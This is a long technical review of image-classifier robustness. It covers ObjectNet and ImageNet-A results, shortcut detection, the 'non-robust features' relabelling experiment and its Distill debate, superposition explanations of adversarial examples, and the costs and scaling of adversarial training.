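ObjectNet's photographs were chosen without using any classifier's results, so the failure rate on them is a fairer measure than the rate on ImageNet-A. It still doesn't represent the failure rate on everyday photographs, because ObjectNet includes objects in unusual positions and places, such as a chair lying on its back in a bathroom.

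### Better generalisation, or more familiar pictures?

Both collections were extremely hard for the networks of their time, but newer networks do well on them. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet's ImageNet categories. Seed-ViT, the image network described in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), is smaller and scores a little lower. Perception Encoder and its rival SigLIP 2 still have the highest averages in *IronViT* (2026), which compares networks on ImageNet and four of its variants, including ImageNet-A.

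| Network | Parameters, in billions | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, small | 0.1 | 76.2% | 45.1% | 70.7% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| Seed-ViT | about 0.5 | 83.6% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

All of these networks choose labels the way CLIP does. The large ones do better on the "difficult" collections than on ImageNet. This is partly because ImageNet's 1,000 labels require a classifier to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, while ImageNet-A leaves out such fine distinctions.

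The most obvious change since 2019 is in the training data. ImageNet's usual training set has 1.2 million photographs, whereas Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion pairs of images and text. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained ResNet-50 on about ten times more data than usual, but its score rose only to 11.4%. They concluded that better network designs were more promising, and one design reached 28.2%. Training on repainted photographs, which make networks rely on shape, added only 0.13 percentage points, and adversarial training lowered the score.

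Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. The networks may have learned more generally what objects look like, or they may have seen so many pictures that overturned chairs and swimming alligators are now familiar. In the second case, they would fail again on things rarely pictured on the web. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

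The most direct way to decide would be to delete every training image that resembles a test photograph, retrain the network and measure how much its score drops. That is a lot of work with billions of images, but there is also indirect evidence.

ImageNet-A is a poor guide here because its photographs came from public websites, and a network's web training data may include some of them, or close copies. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem. They put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet photograph, so that anyone can search for leaked copies, and forbade training on the photographs. Since their workers took the photographs specifically for the dataset, the web can't have been full of copies beforehand. A score of 88.2% on ObjectNet therefore probably reflects more than memory of particular pictures, though the web must contain many other photographs of chairs at odd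 angles.

The small and large versions of Perception Encoder drew on the same 5.4 billion image-text pairs, but they score 62.4% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet they are only seven points apart. Having similar pictures in the training data is therefore not enough for a high score on ImageNet-A. The large network doesn't necessarily generalise better, because it may just remember more of its training data, and it also takes higher-resolution images.

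Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the large version's scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A by more than a point each, but its ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. Videos often show an object from changing angles, which may explain the gains, though these videos' captions were also unusually detailed.

Two older experiments fit the sceptical view better. Alcorn's network recognised odd poses of the objects it was retrained on, but few odd poses of other objects. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 pictures, and saw no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. Both experiments used small networks and little data by present standards, so they can't show what happens at the scale of billions.

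The two explanations are also less opposed than they sound. People have seen chairs from many sides too, and we still credit them with understanding what a chair is. Needing examples of every new combination would count against a network, and AlexNet seemed to need them for buses. The ObjectNet scores suggest that large networks no longer need such examples for household objects, but they don't show whether the same is true for pictures that are scarce on the web, such as medical scans.

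### Finding irrelevant cues and removing them

A network can score well on difficult photographs and still rely on shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for these shortcuts. It uses a language model to propose a cue that a classifier may depend on, then generates or edits pictures to test the proposal. Once it has a candidate cue, it makes one set of pictures with the object and the cue and another with the object alone. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the program revises the proposal and tries again, usually reaching an answer after two to four rounds.

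To check the method, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of planted weakness. Each classifier lowered its score for an object when a certain cue was missing. The program did better when it could revise its first hypothesis. A planted rule is probably easier to find than one learned in training, but the program also found cues in networks without planted weaknesses. CLIP recognised teachers by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, a later version of the detector in Alcorn's experiment, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

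The finding about pedestrians is more serious than the one about teachers. A teacher outside a classroom looks like anyone else, so a person would also rely on the classroom to identify one. A pedestrian is just as visible away from a crosswalk, and that is where it is most dangerous for a self-driving car to miss one.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to remove such cues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's movements. In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to recognise blond hair in portraits. Few of the blond people are men, so a network can learn to treat a female face as evidence of blond hair. The method changes a portrait of a blond woman until the network no longer labels her blond, and sometimes the result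 is a blond man. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, labels the altered portrait "blond" because the hair is still blond. The portrait is then added to the training data, and the network is trained again.

Bender and colleagues report that this worked better than rival methods on five datasets, including tissue slides in which the hospital's scanner and stains partly predicted the correct label. They also cite evidence that large models trained on such slides learn differences between scanners and laboratories, which seriously harms their diagnoses. This evidence supports the sceptics, at least for specialised images, because even very large models had not learned to ignore the scanner.

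The method doesn't need a list of suspect cues, but its teacher has to know which feature should decide the label. Anyone can judge that for hair colour, but it may take a pathologist to judge it for a tissue slide.

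## Networks that learned correct labels from mislabelled images

Crosswalks, hospital tokens and blond hair are all visible, so a person can decide whether a classifier should rely on them. Classifiers may also rely on cues that nobody can see. The best evidence for this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and Engstrom, who had also worked on the rifle photograph, were part of the team. The team trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong to any human viewer, and the networks then labelled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

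### Dogs filed under "cat"

The experiment uses adversarial examples as training data:

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. Take one of the training photographs, such as a dog, and pick a new label for it, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly with a targeted attack until the network labels it "cat".
4. File the altered picture under "cat", although people still see a dog.
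5. Do the same with every other training photograph.
6. Train a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and on nothing else.
7. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The attack could move a CIFAR-10 picture by a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, alters each by about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 steps in an image file. The team also used "restricted ImageNet", which sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad groups. They either drew each new label at random or used a fixed rule that moved every category to the next label on the list, so that all the dogs in restricted ImageNet were labelled "cats".

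| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 right. In restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories are dogs, so a program that always answered "dog" would score 58% if each category has the same number of test photographs, as in ImageNet itself. The new network could not have learned to always answer "dog", because under the fixed rule only insect pictures were labelled "dog" in training, and they made up only about a tenth of the set. To reach 64.4%, the network must have labelled at least 39% of the real dogs correctly, even if it got every other animal right.

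The result surprised people because researchers had tended to treat adversarial perturbations as accidents of the many dimensions of image space or of chance patterns in the training sample. If a perturbation towards "cat" only exploited a quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new network recognise ordinary cats. The visible animals would not have helped either, because they were unrelated to the random labels, and under the fixed rule they trained the network to call dogs cats. So the perturbations must have contained something that ordinary photographs of cats also contain.

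Ilyas and colleagues checked this with a second test of the networks trained under the fixed rule. A network that had learned from the visible objects would give an ordinary photograph the next label on the list, while one that had learned from the perturbations would give it the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the network gave 43.7% of the photographs the correct label and 16.2% the next one. The team then repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter such a network's label, so these perturbations carried little information about the new labels. The network trained on the resulting images gave only 5.8% of the photographs the correct label and 65.5% the next one, much as a person would after studying the same training set.

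### Useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns responsible useful, non-robust features. They define them for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image x and returns a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average, which means that for some ρ above zero

average of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

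It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image, so that for some γ above zero

average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but an attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

Suppose that dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, and that two features each return +1 or −1 on unaltered photographs and match the label in 90% of them. For both features, the value multiplied by the label averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One feature depends on the shape of the muzzle, and a perturbation within the budget can lower its average by at most 0.1, to 0.7. The other sums a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to all those pixels add up, as they did with the linear classifiers. If they can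 shift the sum by 2 away from the correct label, the average falls to −1.2.

Ordinary training rewards a network only for using features that help predict the label, so it doesn't favour the muzzle over other equally useful features, just as it didn't favour shape in the network trained on stars and moons.

### Taking the fragile patterns out

If these patterns cause the weakness, training on images without them should produce a more robust network. The team could not find and delete the patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they took another photograph at random and changed its pixels until the filter network's last layer before the scores responded almost as it did to the dog. They then labelled the result "dog". Because they chose the starting photograph without regard to its label, whatever remained of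 it should not help predict the new label. As a control, they built a second set using an ordinary network as the filter.

The table gives results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, with attacks of two sizes measured as straight-line distance.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
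| Pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Training on the filtered pictures made a network much more robust without any adversarial training of its own. This isn't an easier way to build a secure system, because making the filter required adversarial training, and much of the filter network's robustness didn't carry over to the new network. But the result shows that the fragility of standard networks trained in the standard way depends on the data.

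Together, the two experiments suggest that a classifier responds to patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images and reports that these features look like noise when isolated. An altered photo of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" may therefore contain patterns that do predict "gibbon" in the photos the network learned from.

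The more widely this evidence holds, the more it counts in the network's favour. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples. It also reports that robust networks do better than standard ones on a set of unaltered test photographs, and attributes the difference to non-robust features misleading the standard networks. If that explanation is right, an invisible pattern can be a shortcut, like the hospital token in the X-ray scans.

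### The exchange in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published several researchers' comments on the experiment, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Preetum Nakkiran's comment was the most direct challenge. He constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. They fooled the network he had built them for but not others, and a new network trained on them did not learn to label ordinary photographs. He also made an artificial dataset of squares. Standard networks trained on it became vulnerable to adversarial examples only if some labels were wrong or the networks overfitted, meaning that they learned accidents of the training sample.

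Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing faults in the networks will therefore not remove the problem. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that adversarial examples are not bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds exist and calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs".

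Gabriel Goh raised the concern that visible features could leak into the new training set through the first network. Engstrom and colleagues show how this could happen, using a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. Suppose the new labels are random, with equal numbers of cats and dogs under each label. In the pictures labelled "cat", the attack raises the feature to 1.1 for the real cats and −0.9 for the dogs, so the average is 0.1. In those labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The attack has created a weak link between a visible feature and the new label, and a network might learn to recognise cats from it.

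The fixed rule prevents this leak. Every picture labelled "cat" is then a dog with a value of −0.9, so the visible feature points to the wrong animal and can only lower the score. Goh measured the leak and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy under random labels. Even so, the 43.7% is safer evidence for invisible features than the 63.3%.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the first one, a process called distillation. He showed that a network can also learn from unaltered photographs that another network has mislabelled. In reply, Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a mediocre network that labels pictures with green backgrounds "frog". A new network trained on its mistakes will associate green with frogs, and will label some real frogs correctly. They said Wallace's explanation restated their own hypothesis, because copying a feature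 helps on new photographs only if the feature was already useful. The new network cannot have copied the first one's weights, since the experiment also works when the two have different designs. Neither side disputed the results, and they seem to disagree mostly about how to describe them.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer contributed evidence that doesn't depend on attacks. They described networks that learned to classify photographs stripped of all but the finest detail, which people find meaningless. They also urged researchers to study more than tiny perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

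*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper that builds on the experiment, states that even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. That is fair for the relabelling result, but Nakkiran's examples limit how many adversarial examples that result can explain.

### Features that share neurons

The relabelling experiment concerns what networks learn from their data, while Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look at how networks store it. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers often picture a feature such as "striped" or "has wheels" as a direction in the space of all such lists. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions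 have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition is common. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 numbers.

Overlapping features interfere. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, and its direction overlaps that of feature j by an amount oᵢⱼ, it adds aᵢ × oᵢⱼ to the reading for j. The total false reading for j is

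a₁o₁ⱼ + a₂o₂ⱼ + a₃o₃ⱼ + …

summed over all the other features. An ordinary photograph activates few features at once, so the total stays small, and the network can learn a negative constant that cancels it.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.05, and the constant is −0.5. An ordinary street scene fully activates four of them, which adds 0.2, too little to offset the constant, so "cat" stays at zero. An attacker instead activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2. Each adds 0.01, for a total of 1, and "cat" rises to 0.5 with no cat in the picture. The sum works like the one for pixels, except that its terms are stored features, and an attacker can exploit it again in every layer.

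Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each input number counts as one feature, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had to store. They could also control superposition indirectly by changing how often the inputs were zero. When most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere with each other, and the model stores more of them.

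The researchers trained 30 models, with the share of active inputs ranging from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with changes one-tenth the length of an average input. Models with more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the model stored its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per unit. In one pair of models that they compared closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the non-robust model.

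Gorton and Lewis then studied a real network, ResNet18, using versions trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. Nobody can list the features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They expected activations to be harder to rebuild when the features were more crowded. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors, which they read as a sign of less superposition.

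The researchers also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated in the last stage of the network. Ordinary photographs activated 126 on average, and photographs altered by a many-step attack activated 351, which is consistent with an attack that changes many features at once. But a one-step attack raised the count only to 128, and one step was enough to change the panda's label to "gibbon", so a wrong label does not seem to require many extra features.

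Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to raise or lower superposition in a real network. They showed that robustness training changes a proxy for superposition, but they could not show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable or estimate how much of the vulnerability it accounts for. They still think it may be the main cause.

### Tests with a bottleneck

In a 2026 conference paper, Stevinson and colleagues came closer to controlling superposition. In their artificial task, each label has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network must pass all the information through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, before it outputs a label. Because the task has an exact rule, the researchers could confirm that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

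The researchers calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between labels, then ran a standard gradient attack for comparison. The two attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were labels, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In a separate test, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added labels and kept the bottleneck the same size.

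They also added a bottleneck to vision transformers trained on real photographs. When an attack made one of these networks label a truck "car", it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", roughly as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions, one per label. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because a two-dimensional space leaves few possible directions for an attack.

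*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the networks' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the bottleneck changed. This suggests that crowding at this point in the network was not the main cause of the vulnerability, since relieving it should then have made the networks robust. Earlier layers may still have been crowded. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

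Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations. He used the toy model with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units, but made 30 of the features strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 in all four settings he tried, whereas standard training dropped none in two of them. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

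But the experiment makes that outcome very likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the faint ones, and the attack budget is about 1, roughly five times the size of a faint feature at full strength. The attacker can overwhelm any faint feature, and the model loses little by giving it up. The toy model also reconstructs numbers instead of predicting labels, so its faint features are not useful by the 2019 definition. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation and that the idea still needs to be tested on real networks.

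The limited evidence from real networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues report work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features differently and found that adversarial training can increase the number in use when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. The number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody knows how common this mechanism is across deep networks.

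### Where the explanations differ

The simplest explanation, that small pushes add up over many pixels, predicts that networks are vulnerable but not that they share vulnerabilities. The networks with random weights that Daniely and Mehalel studied are vulnerable, but nothing would make two of them vulnerable in the same directions. The transfer of attacks between networks therefore suggests that the shared vulnerability comes from something networks learn from their data. If they learn non-robust features, networks that learn the same ones should be vulnerable to the same attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's examples also fit the pattern, since they did not transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

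If superposition explains why attacks transfer, networks must also arrange their features in a similar way. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same artificial task. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged the labels differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When correlations extended across the whole set, the networks arranged the labels in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Features alone don't easily explain the 5%, because all the networks had learned to use the same inputs. But photographs contain many correlations, so both explanations predict that many attacks will transfer between ordinary classifiers.

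The two accounts differ on why perturbations look like noise. On the first account, the perturbation contains patterns that belong to the new label but are too faint or too spread out for people to recognise. According to Gorton and Lewis, it mixes many features whose only connection to the new label is that they share neurons with it. The relabelling experiment favours the first account on this point. If the perturbation towards "car" mostly contained bits of ship, a network trained on it should learn to label ships "car", and its accuracy on ordinary photographs should suffer.

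Goh had described a case that sharpens this objection, in which a feature might combine a reliable visible cue with a fragile part that predicts nothing. Interference would produce roughly this kind of feature, and an attack would change only the fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues point out that under the fixed rule, a network trained on such pictures would attach the visible cue to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, whereas their network classified 43.7% of them correctly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine individually useful features. The experiment requires those features to predict the new label, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

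Both accounts predict that making a network more robust will lower its accuracy, and adversarial training did lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. If accuracy falls because the network has to give up useful information, it should need more photographs to make up the loss, as Ilyas and colleagues conclude. If it falls because the network has to stop packing features together, more neurons should help, even with the same photographs. An experiment that varied the number of photographs and the number of neurons separately could show which matters more, though the answer might differ between tasks. In some cases, the loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a fragile one.

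The explanations conflict only if one of them has to explain every case. A collection of photographs can contain faint patterns that predict "cat", a network can store those patterns in overlapping directions, and an image can have enough pixels for an attacker to manipulate all of those patterns at once. Nakkiran's examples rule out useful features as the only cause, and the relabelling experiment makes interference between unrelated features unlikely to be the only cause.

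Which cause dominates does matter to the complaints about understanding. A network that labels a dog "cat" because of a faint pattern that real cats share is using an informative cue, though not one that people would accept. A network misled by interference may have learned the same cues as people but misread them when an attacker activates them in combinations that no ordinary photograph contains. Its fault would be in where it draws the boundary of "cat", and a larger network with the same knowledge might not have that fault.

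## Whether newer systems still make these errors

Networks trained on billions of pictures do far better on odd photographs than older ones, and they classify by shape more often than by texture. Small perturbations are a harder problem. The standard remedy is still adversarial training, which has only partly worked.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training puts an attack inside this search. If θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its correct label and L for the loss, training looks for the θ that minimises

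average over (x, y) of [ highest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) for any δ within the budget ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change to the photograph while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the trainer minimises the harm that the attacker maximises.

A linear classifier shows how this alters what a network learns. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the worst attack moves the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and a positive score means "cat". One classifier uses a single input that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a weight of 1. Another uses 1,000 inputs that are each 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a weight of 0.1 on each.

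| Classifier, shown a cat | Score | Probability of "cat" | Score under attack | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong input | 1 | 73.1% | 0.9 | 71.1% |
| 1,000 faint inputs | 2 | 88.1% | −8 | 0.03% |

Ordinary training favours the classifier that uses the faint inputs, because that classifier gives the right label a higher probability. Adversarial training instead favours the one that uses the strong input.

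Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a deep network. Researchers approximate it by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moving any pixel value that leaves the allowed range back inside it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps per image in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and they say each round of training then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

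The usual test of the finished network is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four. The result is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, since an attack that nobody has tried might fool it on more photographs. RobustBench, the public ranking, lists a CIFAR-10 network that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence.

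### The best results on ImageNet

Networks without adversarial training have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, but fewer than 1% under even the weakest attack tested.

The table shows what adversarial training has achieved since, with changes limited to four of the 255 steps in an image file (ε = 4/255). The first four rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

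| Network | Unaltered photographs | Under AutoAttack | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 1,000 |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 1,000 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 1,000 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 1,000 |
| ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 5,000 |

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) already reported 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million weights, compared with an earlier best of 49.6%. An attacker can still change Swin-L's answer for 22% of the photographs it normally gets right. The share is 15% for ViT-g, which has about a billion weights. Differences of two or three points between rows mean little, because the test photographs differ. For example, Wang and colleagues list an adversarially trained Swin-L at 59.6% on their larger sample.

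These records are now about two years old. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) found no network newer than 2024 on RobustBench. The best ImageNet entry there was a modified Swin-L with 62.12%, so the ranking did not include ViT-g. In April 2026, a network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 ranking with 73.71% at a budget of eight steps. Either nobody has beaten these results or researchers have become less interested in submitting to the ranking.

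The 71% score also applies only to changes of up to four steps, whereas the students who altered the rifle photograph allowed changes of up to about 25. Training a network against larger changes can make it less accurate against small ones. *A Comprehensive Study* reports that a ResNet-152 trained against 16-step changes got 41.0% right at four steps, while a similar network trained against four-step changes got 46.7%.

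Accuracy also depends on how the attacker is allowed to change the image. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-g only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, then tested it under two other limits. It got 70.4% right when the limit was on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. It got 46.7% right when the limit was on the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The three limits aren't equivalent, so the lower figure may partly reflect a harsher test, but users can't assume that a network trained against one kind of change will resist another.

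### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network with older robust networks, which hides the drawbacks of robustness. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. In his fairest comparison, he matched each robust network with an ordinary one of identical design.

| Test collection and budget | Networks with an exact match | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
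|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps per value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, four steps per value | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, eight steps per value | 10 | 14.0 points |

On ImageNet, a typical ordinary network in this comparison gets about 17 photographs in 100 wrong, and an 8.5-point drop in accuracy would raise that to about 25. The true drop may be larger, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from the original training recipes, and improved recipes exist for many of these designs.

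Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches. The average for CIFAR-100 is larger, at 17.5 points, but it seems to contain a mistake. He reports that the top network on CIFAR-100 scored 75.13%, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. That would put the counterpart at 95.34%, exactly his figure for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier collection.

The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. In 2019, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* reported that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of three ResNets on ImageNet by 20 to 25 points, though this was against changes of up to 16 steps. Its own method, which adapts the training budget to each image, recovered more than ten points but lowered robustness against the largest changes by 13 points. In Bunzel's data, the average ordinary accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose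 from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Over the same period, the best ordinary network improved from 87.5% to 91.0%.

Combining two classifiers can also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. Among networks trained against eight-step changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, the one that comes closest to the best ordinary accuracy, at 4.3 points below it, mixes the answers of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. This system is more useful as a product, but its ordinary classifier presumably still uses fragile patterns, so it is weaker evidence that a single network can do without them.

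A network that cannot use fragile patterns does not necessarily rely on the cues that people use. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers agreed with people only about half the time on two-choice images designed to make the classifiers disagree with each other.

### More photographs and larger networks

The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness should shrink with more training photographs if it is caused by giving up useful patterns, and with more neurons if it is caused by overlapping features. Wang and colleagues varied the number of both photographs and neurons, though they did not set out to test these explanations.

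| Network | Training photographs | Unaltered | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H (larger) | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L, longer training | 13 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H, longer training | 13 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L, longer training | 400 million, with captions | 80.5% | 62.2% |
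| ViT-H, longer training | 1.3 billion, with captions | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, the larger network was only 0.2 points more robust. Giving the smaller network ten times as many photographs, with the same amount of training, added 1.4 points. With the larger collection, the larger network was 2.2 points ahead. The larger network therefore helped little until it had enough photographs to learn from, which slightly favours the explanation based on data. The test is inconclusive because the settings for the two networks also differed in other ways, and nobody measured how much their features overlapped.

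The training in the last row took about 23 times as much computation as the training in the first. Wang and colleagues limited the computation by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then switching to full-size images and three-step attacks for a short final stage. They saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. But going from ViT-H to ViT-g took 60% more computation and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 69.8% to 71.0%, with no change in ordinary accuracy.

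Bartoldson and colleagues tried to calculate where such gains would end. On CIFAR-10 they trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial photographs, and fitted a formula to the results. For a network with N weights and D training images, the predicted loss is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are numbers estimated from the experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Its size depends on the quality of the artificial images, because a network can't make up for unrealistic training pictures by seeing more of them.

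The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. The researchers estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is about a billion times the computation used to train their best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond what they could check. It also assumes existing methods, although they had just matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing better sizes for the network and the dataset.

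The plateau at 90% is partly a fault of the test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would no longer give about a tenth of the attacked images their original label. On these 32 by 32 pixel pictures, a change of eight steps can alter what a person sees. To score 100%, a network would have to give labels that people would reject. Against a ceiling of 90%, the best network is about 16 points short instead of 26.

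Visible alterations are easier to overcome with scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks that had not been adversarially trained. The test images were photographs with coloured shapes laid over them, objects pasted in, or noise and blur added, and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. They took the pictures each network had labelled correctly and measured the share it got wrong after the alteration. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in network size. The two effects overlap because large networks tend to have large training sets.

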